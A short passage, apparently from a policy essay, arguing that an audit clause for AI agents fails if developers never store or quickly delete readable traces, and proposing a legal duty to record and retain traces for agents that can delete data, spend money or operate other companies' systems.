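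A developer could most easily defeat the clause before the audit begins, by never storing readable traces or by deleting them after a day. It would then have little to show the auditor or the broker. The law would need to separately require developers to record traces and keep them for a minimum period, at least for agents that can delete data, spend money or operate other companies' systems.
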